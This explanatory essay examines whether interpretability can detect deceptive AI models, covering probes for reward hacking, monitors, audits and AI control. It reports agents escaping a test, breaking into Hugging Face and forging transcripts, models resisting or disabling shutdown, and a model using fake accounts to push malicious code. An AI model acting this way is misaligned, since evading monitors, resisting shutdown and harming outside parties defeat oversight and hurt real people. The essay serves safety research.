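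Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe a series of disappointments. Saliency maps, for example, are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that a classifier relied on, but one kind barely changed when researchers gave layers of the network random weights. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the neurons involved in one task in a model with 70 billion parameters, but those neurons explained less of the model's performance when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns across many neurons, such as one that represents honesty, and use them to monitor or change the model.

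Their verdict that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford University lists several discoveries about the insides of networks that led to better language and image models. But most of these discoveries made models more capable, so they don't resolve doubts about safety.

The size of AI models is a convincing argument against hoping for readable source code for a whole model, but a weaker one against searching for a single fact. The answer to "was the model cheating?" can be short however large the model is. Size also isn't the only obstacle, since researchers have been unable to fully explain a network with only 432 parameters. Researchers who start from broader patterns still face the hardest step, which is establishing which pattern represents honesty. When Sheshadri and colleagues tested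 an "honesty" direction, it made auditors less successful.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind takes a more moderate position in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda once thought interpretability offered a path to highly reliable safeguards, but now doubts that any current approach does for systems far more intelligent than people. Interpretability methods miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a model computes to measure their progress against. No one can say how much of a model they would have to understand to rule out deception, whether 99 per cent or 99.99. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

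Nanda nevertheless recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several, because even an inaccurate method is useful if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 40 per cent of deceptive models and a method that reads activations misses 70 per cent. If their failures are independent, the two together miss only 28 per cent. If the second method catches only models that the tests also catch, the two together still miss 40 per cent.

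### Whether automated research changes the cost

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes the ambitious side of this debate as seeking a full bottom-up understanding of neural networks. Supporters of that aim can reply that the pessimists are estimating only what human researchers could achieve. Nanda makes an exception for AI systems, saying he can't predict what they would find after doing the equivalent of thousands of years of research. They could, for instance, inspect every feature in a model.

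In the comments on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, one reader suggested that many AI researchers working together might understand a model well enough to build another from the parts they had interpreted. A second proposed that anyone who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, which might contain deception. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts they address. Someone else worried about what might emerge when many parts that make sense individually work together.

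The ambitious approach still attracts interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who argues that most neurons have one main job.

Automation would remove some of the obstacles. Labelling every neuron in a large model mostly takes labour, and AI agents already do part of it. But automation would not make searches like the one for the text that triggers Jane Street's network practical. Without a hint about the designers' choice of words, that search would take about 10¹⁶ years even at a million billion attempts per second. AI researchers might also work out what makes a state an intention, but that requires a good theory, and more experiments may not produce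 one.

Developers would also have to trust the results. A proof assistant can check a mathematical proof regardless of who wrote it, but there is no comparable check for the statement "this model has no hidden goal". Systems capable of doing the research may also be the ones that Amodei wanted people to understand before using them.

### Leads and monitors

Of the purposes developers can use interpretability for, finding leads for an investigation requires the least knowledge, because a lead only has to be worth checking by other means. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model sometimes answered in Russian for no apparent reason. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, natural language autoencoders traced this to malformed training data. Their output contains many made-up details, but a researcher can check the training data to see whether the suggestion is right. A bad lead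 wastes time but doesn't necessarily mislead anyone for long.

A monitor has to meet a higher standard, because it runs all the time and people act on its alarms. It can be imperfect if developers know how often it misses real cases and how often it raises false alarms. This doesn't require luminosity, because cases near the boundary, where Williamson's argument applies, add only a little to the error rate.

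To measure a monitor's error rate, researchers need cases in which they know the right answer. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, in which an agent gets a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Researchers can often confirm from the record that an agent cheated, for example by finding that it copied from an answer key, so they can count the probe's mistakes. This makes monitors for cheating a realistic use of interpretability today. Researchers usually can't confirm from the record that an agent intended to deceive, so a monitor for intentions would have an unknown error rate.

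An incident in July 2026 shows why developers might want monitors that don't rely on text. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. But the evaluation organisation METR found that the agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful forgeries, all of them small.

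A monitor that reads activations as the model runs doesn't depend on such transcripts. A model might still learn to compute in a way that makes the monitor fail, so developers would have to measure the monitor's error rate again for each new model.

### Finding the cause of one incident

Investigators of an incident already know that something went wrong. They need to find out what caused it, and they can do this without understanding the rest of the model or being able to recognise the same cause wherever it occurs.

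Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without examining its activations. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explanation may not hold for other models, since another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

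In a harder case, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models recognising the test.

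The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 suggests that researchers could find out by repeating the exercise in a sealed simulation while suppressing the newer models' awareness of being tested. If the bad behaviour returned, that would support the second explanation. Researchers would also have to check that changing the activations didn't itself cause the behaviour, for instance by making the same change in situations where the model has no reason to suspect a test.

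Some proposed causes are easier to confirm than others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others to a failure of operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Investigators can confirm a security failure by checking the settings of the test environment. "Motivated reasoning" is a claim about how the model reached its decisions, so testing it requires a prediction that an experiment could refute, such as which change to the instructions would have stopped the model. Reading the activations alone is unlikely to be enough, since Bazzani and Mossing found that natural language autoencoders did poorly on questions about what a model would have done without a hint.

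Investigators also need access to the model. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was not available to its own researchers either. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report. The model's developers could in principle read every number in it, but there is no sign in the published reports that anyone did.

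### Assurance that a dangerous goal is absent

Luminosity would help developers rule out a dangerous goal. If such goals were luminous to auditors, auditors who had done everything they could and still didn't know of one could conclude that the system had none. Without luminosity, failing to find one is only evidence that the system has none.

Williamson's argument concerns only borderline cases. Developers have more reason to worry about clear cases, because nobody knows how many of those current methods miss.

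Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous goal, and want a clean audit to reduce this to 0.1 per cent. Even if the audit never raises a false alarm, it must detect about 99.1 per cent of such goals. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it does, auditors would have to find the hidden goals in about 330 test models in a row. AuditBench has only 56 models, and auditors often failed on them even with the best tools. Even 330 successes would only show that the method finds the kinds of goal that researchers know how to plant.

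Amodei compares interpretability to medical scans. Doctors can estimate how many tumours a scan misses because patients with missed tumours eventually become ill, but a model with a hidden goal might show no sign of it until it did serious harm.

Ruling something out is difficult even when the evidence is ordinary text. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that seemed most relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

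That is fairly good assurance about something that leaves a visible trace in a finite archive. A goal may not have caused any visible action yet, and nobody can check every situation in which it might. Similarly, a monitor that reads activations might block many jailbreaks at once, but showing that it blocks all of them requires a claim about every possible prompt.

No other method currently provides this kind of assurance, so the problem is a reason to limit what a model can do rather than to prefer behavioural tests. With such limits, safety wouldn't depend on the model having no dangerous goals. One researcher who works on them wrote in reply to *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that people might want to use a model safely even when they know it is scheming against them, and that interpretability doesn't obviously help much with that.
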